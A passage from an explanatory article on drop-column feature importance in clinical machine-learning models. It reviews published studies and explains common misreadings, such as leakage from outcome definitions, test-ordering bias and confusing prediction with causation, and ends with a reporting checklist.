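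Other teams are more explicit about retraining. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Nomogram for postoperative pathological stratification*, refitted their thyroid cancer model without each variable in turn, keeping the model's penalty fixed. *Predicting Pattern Standard Deviation in Glaucoma* (2025) describes retraining without each factor, averaging ten runs, and comparing the results using paired tests that can detect improvement as well as harm.

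### Removing a whole group

Hospital models often have too many columns for removing one at a time to be informative. In *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Cummins, Gerber and colleagues (2025) instead removed one category of features at a time. They used 3,489 intensive-care stays in Boston, 480 of which ended in death, and their XGBoost model predicted death from data recorded in the first 48 hours. They measured performance on 698 held-out patients, 96 of whom died. They don't say that they retrained the model, but they almost certainly did, since they also built models on chosen subsets of the features.

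The table includes F1, which is high only if the model flags most of the patients who die and few of those who survive.

| Category removed | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.860 | 0.519 |
| Vital signs and clinical assessments | 0.814 | 0.493 |
| Procedures | 0.851 | 0.481 |
| Medications | 0.857 | 0.502 |
| Fluids given and lost | 0.857 | 0.474 |
| Demographics | 0.859 | 0.483 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.867 | 0.514 |

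By AUROC, vital signs and assessments matter most, and the model does slightly better without laboratory tests. By F1, laboratory tests ranked last of the six categories, and removing the fluid records hurt more than removing the vital signs. A hospital that wants to order patients by risk and one that wants to flag a fixed set of them could reasonably rank these categories differently.

Most of the differences in AUROC are too small to interpret. With 96 deaths, the usual formula gives the full model's AUROC a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.91. The published interval of 0.858 to 0.861 is probably for the average of 1,000 bootstrap results, and such an interval narrows with more bootstrap samples even if the number of patients stays the same. Scoring the models on the same patients makes the differences more precise than the AUROCs themselves, so the fall of 0.046 without vital signs may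 well be real. The rise of 0.007 without laboratory tests could easily be chance, or it could come from the number of laboratory columns. The team summarized each test with up to six statistics in each of six 8-hour windows, so one test could take up 36 columns in a model trained on data with only 384 deaths.

The model's built-in importance scores differed from the retraining results. The top four features were statistics from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how well a patient can open their eyes, speak and move, but retraining without any coma-scale features lowered the AUROC only to 0.855. Nurses also record a sedation scale and a bedsore-risk scale that asks about movement and awareness, and the retrained model could use those instead. Blood urea nitrogen was among the top 15 features, but removing every laboratory test did not reduce the model's performance.

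Blood tests may still be useful in stroke care. The model still had the columns for medications and procedures, which doctors had often chosen after seeing the test results.

Laboratory groups matter a great deal in other diseases. *A multidimensional clinical prediction model for early screening of recurrent spontaneous abortion* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.927 for a model with six groups of features, most of them laboratory markers. The AUROC fell to 0.856 without three tests for antibodies linked to blood clots, and to 0.862 without the markers of inherited clotting disorders. Without the thyroid and other hormone measures, it was still 0.922. The top two groups switch places when ranked by accuracy, which fell to 0.758 without the antibody tests and 0.756 without the inherited markers.

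Some teams remove groups of inputs from many learning algorithms to see whether the ranking depends on the algorithm. *Use of machine learning models to predict mortality in dialysis patients* (2025) describes 570 experiments that removed ten clinical groups, one at a time, from each of 19 algorithms under three tuning goals.

### The outcome and the time horizon

A test that is useful for recognizing an illness may be of little use for predicting who will get it. Kate, Perez and colleagues (2016) compared the two tasks in *Prediction and detection models for acute kidney injury in hospitalized older adults*, using 25,521 stays by patients over 60 at 15 Wisconsin hospitals. In 2,258 of those stays, the patient developed acute kidney injury, meaning the kidneys suddenly failed to filter properly. The prediction model estimated, 24 hours after admission, whether this would happen later in the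 stay. The detection model had to recognize the injury when it occurred.

Both were logistic regressions, and the team repeated the full training and ten-fold cross-validation after removing each group:

| Features removed | AUROC for prediction | AUROC for detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.660 | 0.743 |
| Laboratory values | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| Medications | 0.647 | 0.728 |
| Other illnesses | 0.625 | 0.705 |

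Laboratory values were the most important group for detecting kidney injury and the least important for predicting it, probably because blood chemistry changes along with kidney function. Urea rises as filtering slows, so the last urea result before a patient meets the definition of kidney injury is partly a measurement of that injury. A day after admission, most of these patients' kidneys were still working normally, and their history, such as an earlier kidney injury or respiratory failure, predicted the injury.

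The "laboratory values" group in Kate and colleagues' study includes heart rate, temperature and blood pressure, and it leaves out creatinine because creatinine defines the outcome. The fall from 0.743 to 0.668 therefore measures the combined contribution of several blood tests and vital signs, and it doesn't show how they would rank against each other.

A ranking can change with how far ahead a model predicts, even when the outcome stays the same. Rong, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning model for clinical outcome prediction*, trained nine versions of a neural network to predict deaths among 2,579 intensive-care patients with COVID-19, from the present to 96 hours ahead. They removed each monitoring measure in turn over 20 random splits of training and validation data. The ratio of the oxygen level in a patient's blood to the share of oxygen in the air they breathed was the most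 important measure, and its lead grew as the outcome approached. A general score of organ failure came second. The gap between them is hard to interpret because the organ-failure score includes a breathing component, so each measure can partly replace the other.

The time of prediction also determines which test results are available. In *Serial 12-Lead Electrocardiogram–Based Deep-Learning Model for Hospital Admission Prediction* (2025), a random forest predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit. Among patients with several heart tracings, for whom the prediction came later, all four columns for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, ranked in the top ten. Among all patients, none did, probably because many had no laboratory results yet. These rankings used the forest's own importance scores, but the same missing results would also affect a drop-column ranking.

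How well the remaining inputs make up for the dropped ones also depends on the comparison group. *Research on key indicators for diagnosis and prediction of rheumatoid arthritis* (2026) describes retraining two models without their most influential indicators. Both had an AUROC above 0.95 before the removal. Afterwards, the model that separated patients from healthy people still reached 0.91, while the one that separated them from a second patient group fell to 0.81.

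### Body temperature in COVID-19 and influenza

Yanamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *A vital sign-based prediction algorithm for differentiating COVID-19 versus seasonal influenza*, used the records of 3,883 patients in West Virginia, of whom 747 had COVID-19, 1,223 had influenza and 1,913 tested negative for COVID-19. An XGBoost model sorted patients into these three groups using their vital signs, age, sex, race, reason for the visit and month.

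When the team removed temperature, accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. Removing the other vital signs one after another, including heart rate, had little further effect. When the team kept only one vital sign at a time, temperature again helped the most.

But they removed the columns "in the internal validation set", after training, and report no retraining for this test, so they blanked each column instead of dropping it. They had also excluded every patient with a missing vital sign, so the training data had no missing temperatures from which the trees could learn which branch such a patient should follow.

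The loss of 15 points therefore shows how much this model relied on temperature. A model retrained without temperature would probably lose less, because it could rely more on heart rate, age and the month. Fever raises the heart rate, and the influenza patients averaged 94 beats per minute, compared with 83 in both other groups. The finding that heart rate hardly mattered is also specific to this model, which had learned to use heart rate alongside temperature and was not retrained.

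In the model that separated influenza from COVID-19, blanking the month at the validation step lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.84. When the team retrained the model with the season in place of the month, performance was similar to the original, because the season carries much of the same information. These results might not hold in a later winter. The influenza cases came largely from before the pandemic and the COVID-19 cases from spring 2020 onward, so the date partly revealed which set of records a patient came from.

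### Retraining without a single blood test

In several recent papers, researchers remove one laboratory measure at a time, and the results depend heavily on the model's other inputs. *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease* (2026) describes a "leave-top1-out" analysis. In three of the models, the top feature was the estimated filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood. After the team removed it and retrained the models, creatinine became the top feature in all three, and the ranking of the other features hardly changed.

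The paper presents this as evidence that the rankings are stable, but laboratories calculate the filtration rate from creatinine, usually along with age and sex. Creatinine took the filtration rate's place because it contains most of the same information, so measuring how much the models depend on kidney function would require removing both together.

A measure without such an obvious substitute can also have a score too small to interpret. *Machine learning prediction of 1-year thrombosis risk in membranous nephropathy* (2026) studies blood clots in patients with a kidney disease that leaks protein into the urine. The model bases its predictions on the most similar past patients, so deleting a column and comparing patients without it amounts to a refit. The AUROC was 0.810 with all the features, 0.795 without the course of each patient's albumin (a blood protein), and 0.821 without the course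 of their neutrophils (a type of white blood cell). Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±0.08. The paper gives no interval for the differences, so the data don't show that albumin improves the predictions more than neutrophils do, or that either improves them at all.

Ashrafi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced prediction of ventilator-associated pneumonia in patients with traumatic brain injury*, removed 15 features, including potassium and urea, one at a time from a model with an AUROC of 0.94, and report that every removal made the model worse. They say they recalculated the AUROC after each removal but don't say clearly whether they retrained the model. If they didn't, a decline every time would be unsurprising, because the model could not adjust how it used the remaining features to compensate.

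*Identifying Systemic Lupus Erythematosus From Serum Proteomic Profiles Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses a more careful design to look for blood proteins that identify lupus, an autoimmune disease. The team ranked the proteins with three quick scores, took those in the top 20 on any score, and retrained the model without each one in turn. They explain that the quick scores show which features influence a prediction, but "the model prediction itself could be wrong". A protein can strongly influence a model and still make it worse, and only measuring performance will reveal that.

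### Choosing which tests to collect

A drop-column ranking is most useful for deciding which data a model needs, and a hospital can use the same comparison to evaluate data it is thinking of adding.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) tested whether heart-tracing measurements or written notes improved a model that predicted death within 30 days. The baseline model used data from the first six hours of intensive care that hospitals already record in structured form. Among 9,806 held-out patients, no version with the extra data did better, and the 95% interval for every paired difference on the main outcome included zero. This held even among patients who had a heart tracing or a radiology report. Yet one tracing measurement ranked 13th of 1,827 features in the model that included the tracings. Someone who saw only that ranking might have paid to connect the heart-tracing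 machines to the prediction system.

An importance score of zero in one mortality model is no reason for doctors to stop ordering electrocardiograms, which they use to diagnose heart attacks and dangerous rhythms.

Retraining can also show when to collect data. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* (2026) describes 414 patients whose hearts had stopped outside a hospital. A model with 91 features predicted whether they would recover good brain function, with an AUROC of 0.983. Adding the first 24 hours of data raised the AUROC by 0.027, and adding the next 24 hours raised it by another 0.004, which was not statistically significant. A hospital could therefore make the forecast after one day with little loss of discrimination, though doctors may have other reasons to wait. The model reached an AUROC of 0.965 without the neurological examination,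 and a model with only the 47 measures of clotting and inflammation reached 0.844.

These comparisons leave out the time and money each measurement takes. A nurse can record vital signs in a few minutes, while some antibody tests are expensive and slow. A performance drop of 0.005 may justify recording a temperature but not ordering a special test. Tests run on the same blood sample share most of their cost, so a hospital saves little by dropping potassium from a panel it will order anyway.

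### Building a smaller model

A ranking can also suggest which features to keep in a smaller model that is easier to maintain, but the top-ranked features are often not the best small set. *Machine learning prediction of PICC-associated thrombotic complications in critically ill patients* (2026) tested smaller random forests for predicting blood clots around a catheter in a vein. The AUROC was 0.809 with all 29 features, 0.773 with the 15 highest in the forest's own ranking, and 0.745 with the top five.

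The paper describes the 15-feature model as keeping 95.5% of the full model's discriminative ability, but it kept 88% of the full model's margin above chance (0.5). Some of the loss may have been avoidable. The top 15 included both prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, and the INR, which laboratories calculate from it, as well as both hemoglobin and the red blood cell count. Retraining without one member of each pair would probably have shown that the model didn't need both, freeing two places for features that added new information.

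The emergency admission model had the same problem. When the team cut its 353 features to the top ten, four of those ten were troponin columns, and its AUROC among patients with several heart tracings fell from 0.911 to 0.862.

Stenwig and colleagues examined how much the choice of features matters for their intensive-care model. They took the 20 features that the full model relied on most, trained 20,000 models on ten of them each, and tested every model on the same held-out patients. The average AUROC was 0.811, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The model with the ten highest-ranked features reached 0.823, and the model with the ten ranked 11th to 20th reached 0.806.

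The best feature set reached 0.832. It included creatinine, which had ranked 14th in the full model, and left out ventilator use and urea, which had ranked second and third. Picking the best of 20,000 results on one test set exaggerates its performance, so this set may not be better than many others. But the combination can matter, since the worst set scored 0.759, slightly below a model with only three features (heart rate, creatinine and the movement part of the coma scale).

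Because many feature sets perform almost equally well, a hospital can choose among them for practical reasons, such as which measurements its staff record reliably for every patient. It can then remove features one at a time, as Molnar advises, and test the final model on patients whose data were not used to make these choices.

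## Common misreadings of clinical rankings

Most mistakes with clinical rankings happen after the computation, when someone turns a feature's ranking into a claim about patients. Some of the best-documented cases come from studies that scored features without retraining, but retraining would not have prevented these mistakes and could have made some of them harder to notice.

### Taking an order for a result

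A blood test may rank high only because the model uses the fact that a doctor ordered it, though readers tend to assume that the model uses the result.

Schwab, DuMont Schütte and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Predictive Models for COVID-19*, used the records of 5,644 patients at a São Paulo hospital to predict who would test positive for the coronavirus. Few patients had every test, so the team estimated the missing results from each patient's other measurements and added flags to mark the estimates. In the best model, the flag for arterial lactic acid accounted for 71.7% of the total importance. A reader who saw "arterial lactic acid" at the top of a chart could easily conclude that the infection changes a patient's acid level, but the flag records only whether that level was estimated.

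Schwab and colleagues suggest that doctors chose whom to test partly from signs that the data set did not record. They add that only standardized testing rules would reveal those signs. The percentage also makes the flag look stronger than it was, because the flag accounted for most of the importance in a model that predicted weakly, with an AUROC of 0.66.

The team does not describe retraining the model. If it had deleted the flag and retrained, the flag might have scored close to zero. Laboratories usually measure arterial lactic acid in the same blood sample as pH and carbon dioxide, so those results would be missing for mostly the same patients, and their flags could replace the deleted one. A model may therefore use information about doctors' ordering habits even if one flag has a low drop-column score.

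Doctors' testing habits predict outcomes because doctors test sicker patients more often, and at unusual hours. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how hospital processes affect the predictive value of 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. Hospitals usually draw routine blood samples early in the morning so the results are ready for doctors' rounds. A sample taken at another time often means that someone was worried about the patient. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does.

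If analysts keep only patients with complete results, their sample is unusually sick, and so are the people the ranking describes. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

Filling in missing lab values doesn't fully hide which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that estimated the missing values among 39 blood measurements. The researchers acknowledge that their prediction model could still partly detect the ordering pattern, so they ran control analyses to measure how much it contributed.

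An analyst can run a similar check by training one model on ordering patterns, one on results, and one on both. These are the AUROCs of gradient-boosting models on 45,805 held-out admissions to a Boston hospital, 1,088 of which ended in death:

| Outcome | Ordering patterns | Results and vital signs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Sepsis | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
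| Acute kidney injury | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

The ordering patterns predicted death almost as well as the test results did, but dropping them from the combined model lowered its AUROC for death by only 0.002. A hospital could mistakenly conclude that ordering habits don't matter to its model. The drop is small because the two groups of features overlap, probably in part because a missing result often means the test wasn't ordered.

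Shapley values gave a very different impression of the sepsis model. Among patients with abnormal results and heavy testing, they assigned 41% of the credit for the predictions to the ordering patterns and 30% to the results.

The difference between a test order and a test result matters when a hospital acts on a ranking. If the hospital starts testing every patient because lactic acid ranked high, the flag for whether the test was ordered will be the same for everyone and will no longer predict anything.

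### Predicting a diagnosis from its own definition

A feature can also rank high because doctors use it to define the outcome. Ristori, Ruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, trained models on data from 477 patients at a hospital in Rome, of whom 251 had sepsis, 100 had septic shock and 126 had neither. The septic shock model had an AUROC of 0.985. Its most influential features were lactate, the use of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and the SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs.

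Doctors diagnose septic shock when a patient with sepsis needs vasopressors to maintain blood pressure and has high lactate. A model with both facts as inputs already has most of the diagnosis. Drop-column importance doesn't reveal this, and it tends to give such variables the highest scores because the other features cannot fully replace them.

Ristori and colleagues tested for the problem by removing the severity scores and the variables in the definition of shock, then retraining the same type of model on the same patients. The AUROC fell to 0.734, which better indicates how much the model could help a doctor who has not yet made the diagnosis. They acknowledge that the full model may largely reproduce established diagnostic rules.

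The same test lowered the AUROC for sepsis only from 0.984 to 0.963, and the team concludes that most of the signal does not depend on the diagnostic criteria. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because, for sepsis, the team removed only the total scores and apparently left in the measurements from which doctors calculate SOFA, such as creatinine, bilirubin, blood pressure and the coma scale. A retrained model could reconstruct much of the score from them. The most influential feature in the sepsis model was C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Doctors commonly use it to help decide whether a patient has an infection, which a diagnosis of sepsis requires.

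To catch this mistake, the analyst can compare the outcome's definition with the feature list and remove any feature that appears in the definition or is a component of a score used in it. The Wisconsin study of kidney injury did part of this by leaving out creatinine.

### Deleting a feature because the model improved without it

A negative drop-column score can look like proof that a feature is useless. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of lipid metabolic parameters with cumulative live birth rate in PCOS*, studied 413 women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, who were having their first cycle of in vitro fertilization. The model predicted whether a woman would have at least one live birth as a result, as 313 of them did. The lasso reduced 18 candidate features to 11. The team then removed the remaining features one at a time and measured the AUROC on a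 validation set of 123 women:

| Feature removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.748 |
| Age | 0.756 |
| Testosterone | 0.752 |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.748 |
| All three | 0.760 |

The team dropped all three inputs, but the 95% intervals for the two models' AUROC overlap almost entirely, at 0.639 to 0.857 for the full model and 0.653 to 0.867 for the smaller one. If live births were as common in the validation set as in the whole group, about 93 of the women had one and 30 did not, so AUROC compares about 2,800 pairs. The smaller model's gain of 0.012 means it ranked about 33 more pairs correctly. That whole gain could come from a single woman without a live birth, if the smaller model ranked her below 33 more of the women who had one.

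The final evaluation also used the same 123 women, which makes the smaller model look better than it is likely to be on new patients. The paper also gives a bootstrap-corrected AUROC, 0.775 for the smaller model and 0.770 for the full one, but this correction accounts for the choice of features only if the team repeated that choice within every bootstrap sample. A safer design would choose the features by cross-validation among the 290 training patients and use the other 123 only once, at the end.

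Other evidence also suggests that the three features are not useless. All the women were under 40 and most were close to 30, so age varied too little to have much effect on the predictions. The model also included embryo quality, which probably accounts for part of any effect of age. Women who had a live birth had clearly higher HDL cholesterol than the others, but when HDL cholesterol was removed, the model still had apolipoprotein A, the main protein in HDL particles, which could take its place.

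Removing all three features at once was also risky because, when features overlap, their separate changes may not add up to the joint change. Molnar advises removing one feature at a time for this reason. Here the separate changes of 0.008, 0.004 and 0 happen to add up to the joint change of 0.012. Chen and colleagues also retrained and tested the eight-feature model, so they would have seen a large loss.

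Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026), in *SelectArena*, tested how well drop-column scores work for choosing many features at once. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, compared 15 ways of choosing a fixed number of features from 71 real data sets. The team then trained five types of model on the features that each method chose. These are the results for four of the methods:

| Method | Elo rating | Stability | Share of chosen features that were real | Seconds per 1,000 features |
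|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest's built-in importance | 1,306 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 45 |
| F-test (scores each feature alone) | 1,227 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| Drop-column importance | 1,150 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 6,305 |
| Random choice | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.006 |

The Elo rating summarizes how often one method's features gave better predictions than another's. A method rated 150 points above another wins about 70% of their comparisons. Drop-column importance therefore beat random choice about 70% of the time and lost to the random forest's scores about as often.

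Stability measures how similar a method's chosen features are when the team resamples the cases, and values below 0.40 are poor. The team also added noise columns to the data until they made up a third of all columns, then counted how many of the chosen features were original ones. Drop-column importance did only slightly better than chance.

Drop-column importance exceeded the benchmark's one-hour limit for each method in 23.5% of runs, but this probably explains only part of the result. Random features filled the remaining places in only 7.5% of runs, and the method did slightly worse without them. Overlapping features are a likelier cause, because they all score near zero and tiny differences that change from sample to sample decide their order.

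Recomputing the scores after each deletion should help. One method in the benchmark removes features step by step, but it ran out of time in 47% of runs, so its low rating is weak evidence against that approach.

### Concluding that every feature is necessary

Rankings can also mislead when every removal lowers performance. Ashrafi and colleagues concluded that each of the 15 features in their pneumonia model "contributes uniquely" to its accuracy because removing any one of them lowered the AUROC. But they measured these drops in a single sample of 836 patients with brain injuries, 251 of them in the test set.

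The team ranked the candidate features before dividing the patients into training and test sets. The 15 selected features were therefore chosen partly because they happened to fit the test patients, and removing any of them would lose some of that chance fit. The team also planned to keep deleting features as long as a deletion raised the AUROC. This procedure can only end with a set of features in which no single removal helps, and here it ended immediately, with all 15 still in place.

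The published 95% interval for the full model, 0.935 to 0.954, seems to come from running the model several times and leaves out most of the variation between patients. If pneumonia was as common in the test set as in the whole group, the usual formula for 251 patients gives a wider interval of about 0.91 to 0.97.

Several of the 15 features had almost the same average in patients with and without pneumonia. Heart rate averaged 87.2 beats per minute in both groups, and hemoglobin averaged 12.6. Such features can still help a flexible model, for example if unusually high and unusually low heart rates are both more common in patients with pneumonia. But if five of the features were useless, and removing each was equally likely to raise or lower the AUROC, all five removals would lower it only about 3% of the time. Because removing each of the 15 features lowered the AUROC, an analyst should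 suspect that the procedure favors the full model. Adding a random column, as Parr and colleagues did, would help to check this. If removing that column also lowers the AUROC, the other declines are not evidence that the features matter.

The feature with the largest drop, time in intensive care, has a more serious problem: it may be partly a result of the pneumonia. Patients who developed pneumonia spent an average of 11.7 days in intensive care, compared with 3.3 days for the others, and according to the paper, this kind of pneumonia prolongs hospital stays. The model also used the total length of the hospital stay and whether the patient had a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe that doctors often make when a patient needs a ventilator for a long time. When a prediction would be useful, nobody yet knows how long the patient will stay.

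Length of stay is partly a consequence of pneumonia, though not part of its definition, so it inflates the model's accuracy much as vasopressors did for septic shock. The analyst can prevent this by recording when each feature becomes known and deleting any that become known after the prediction is made. Without the length-of-stay features, the AUROC of 0.94 would probably be much lower, and the ranking of the remaining features could change.

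### Treating one model's ranking as a fact about the disease

Papers often present a ranking as a list of the main risk factors for a disease, although another model trained on the same patients might produce a different list. Kwon, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Medical Record–Based Machine Learning Approach*, used the records of 16,793 patients in Seoul to predict death within 30 days of a procedure to open or bypass blocked heart arteries. They trained four types of model, with AUROCs from 0.93 to 0.99, and published the ten most important features for each. These are the top three:

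| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Systolic blood pressure | Diastolic blood pressure | Breathing rate |
| Random forest | Aspartate aminotransferase (an enzyme) | Arterial carbon dioxide | Arterial pH |
| Gradient boosting | Serum protein | Age | Phosphorus |
| Neural network | Phosphorus | Arterial carbon dioxide | Hemoglobin |

The four top-ten lists contain 24 different features, and only arterial oxygen appears on all of them. Serum protein and age appear only on the list for gradient boosting, the most accurate model, where serum protein ranked first. If the team had trained only that model, a reader might have concluded that serum protein is the main warning sign after heart procedures.

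Some of the disagreement between the models' rankings comes from how the team scored the features. It used permutation importance for logistic regression and the neural network, the built-in score for the random forest, and the number of times a feature appeared in the trees for gradient boosting. But logistic regression and the neural network shared only five of their top ten features, even though the team scored both by permutation. Using drop-column importance for all four models would put the scores on the same scale, but each score would still depend on the learning algorithm.

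Many combinations of features predicted death about equally well, so the data did not support a single list. The table had 3,364 features, and only 178 patients died. Gradient boosting reached an AUROC of 0.98 with laboratory values alone, and 0.95 with either medications or vital signs alone.

Even the agreement on arterial oxygen is hard to interpret. The models' inputs also included which measurements were missing, and doctors are more likely to take arterial blood from unstable patients. Arterial oxygen may therefore rank high on every list partly because ordering the test is itself a sign of instability. The four models were trained on the same records, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

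Rankings may also not transfer between hospitals. When Kwon and colleagues tested the models at a hospital in Ulsan, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.90 for gradient boosting and from 0.98 to 0.79 for the random forest. They suggest that hospitals would do better with models built on their own records. A ranking from a model whose performance drops this much elsewhere partly reflects the first hospital's patients, records and practices.

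An analyst who wants to make claims about a disease should train several learners of similar accuracy, score them all the same way on the same splits, and report the range of ranks for each feature. Repeating the analysis at another hospital is a stronger test.

### Treating a value because it ranks high

The most dangerous misreading is that changing an important feature would change the outcome. In the models from Rome, vasopressor use was one of the two most influential predictors of death in hospital. Like the ventilators in the intensive-care model, these drugs are a sign that the patient was already in danger.

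Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis. Doctors give vasopressors to 300 of them, and 120 of these patients die. Of the other 700, 35 die. A model that knows only who got the drug predicts a 40% risk of death for the first group and 5% for the second. Without that column, the model gives everyone the average risk of 15.5%, and the mean squared error rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.35², or 0.026. These records don't reveal what would have happened to the 300 patients without the drug:

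| Deaths among the 300 without the drug | Effect of the drug | Drop-column importance |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | Prevents 90 deaths | 0.026 |
| 120 | None | 0.026 |
| 60 | Causes 60 deaths | 0.026 |

The importance is the same whether the drug saves lives, does nothing or kills, because the hospital's records are identical in all three cases.

Laboratory values raise the same problem. High lactate predicts death largely because it is a sign of failing circulation. Lowering lactate without restoring circulation would leave the patient in danger.

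A low drop-column score, like a high one, is a poor guide to treatment. If a hospital always corrects dangerously high potassium in time, a patient's potassium on admission may add little to a model's prediction of death, even though the condition would kill people if left untreated.

Researchers can assume, without saying so, that changing a feature will help patients because the feature helps predict their outcomes. Ristori and colleagues found that smoking was more important in their model of death within 90 days than it had been for earlier deaths, and suggested that addressing risk factors such as smoking may be essential for improving long-term survival. The excellent reasons to help patients stop smoking come from other research. Testing whether changing a feature would help requires a randomized trial, or at least a study designed to separate the feature's effect from the reasons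 some patients have it.

### What a report should state

Readers can check for most of these mistakes if a published ranking comes with the following information:

- how the researchers defined the outcome, and which features are part of that definition
- when the model makes its prediction, and when each feature becomes known
- whether the researchers retrained the model after each removal, and whether they tuned it again
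- which columns they removed together, including the flags for missing values
- how well a model predicts from ordering patterns alone
- the full model's performance, and each drop in the original units as well as in percentages
- an interval for each drop, and the number of patients in the smaller outcome group
- which patients the researchers used to choose the features, and which they saved for the final test
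- how the ranking changed with other learners, other splits of the data and, if possible, another hospital
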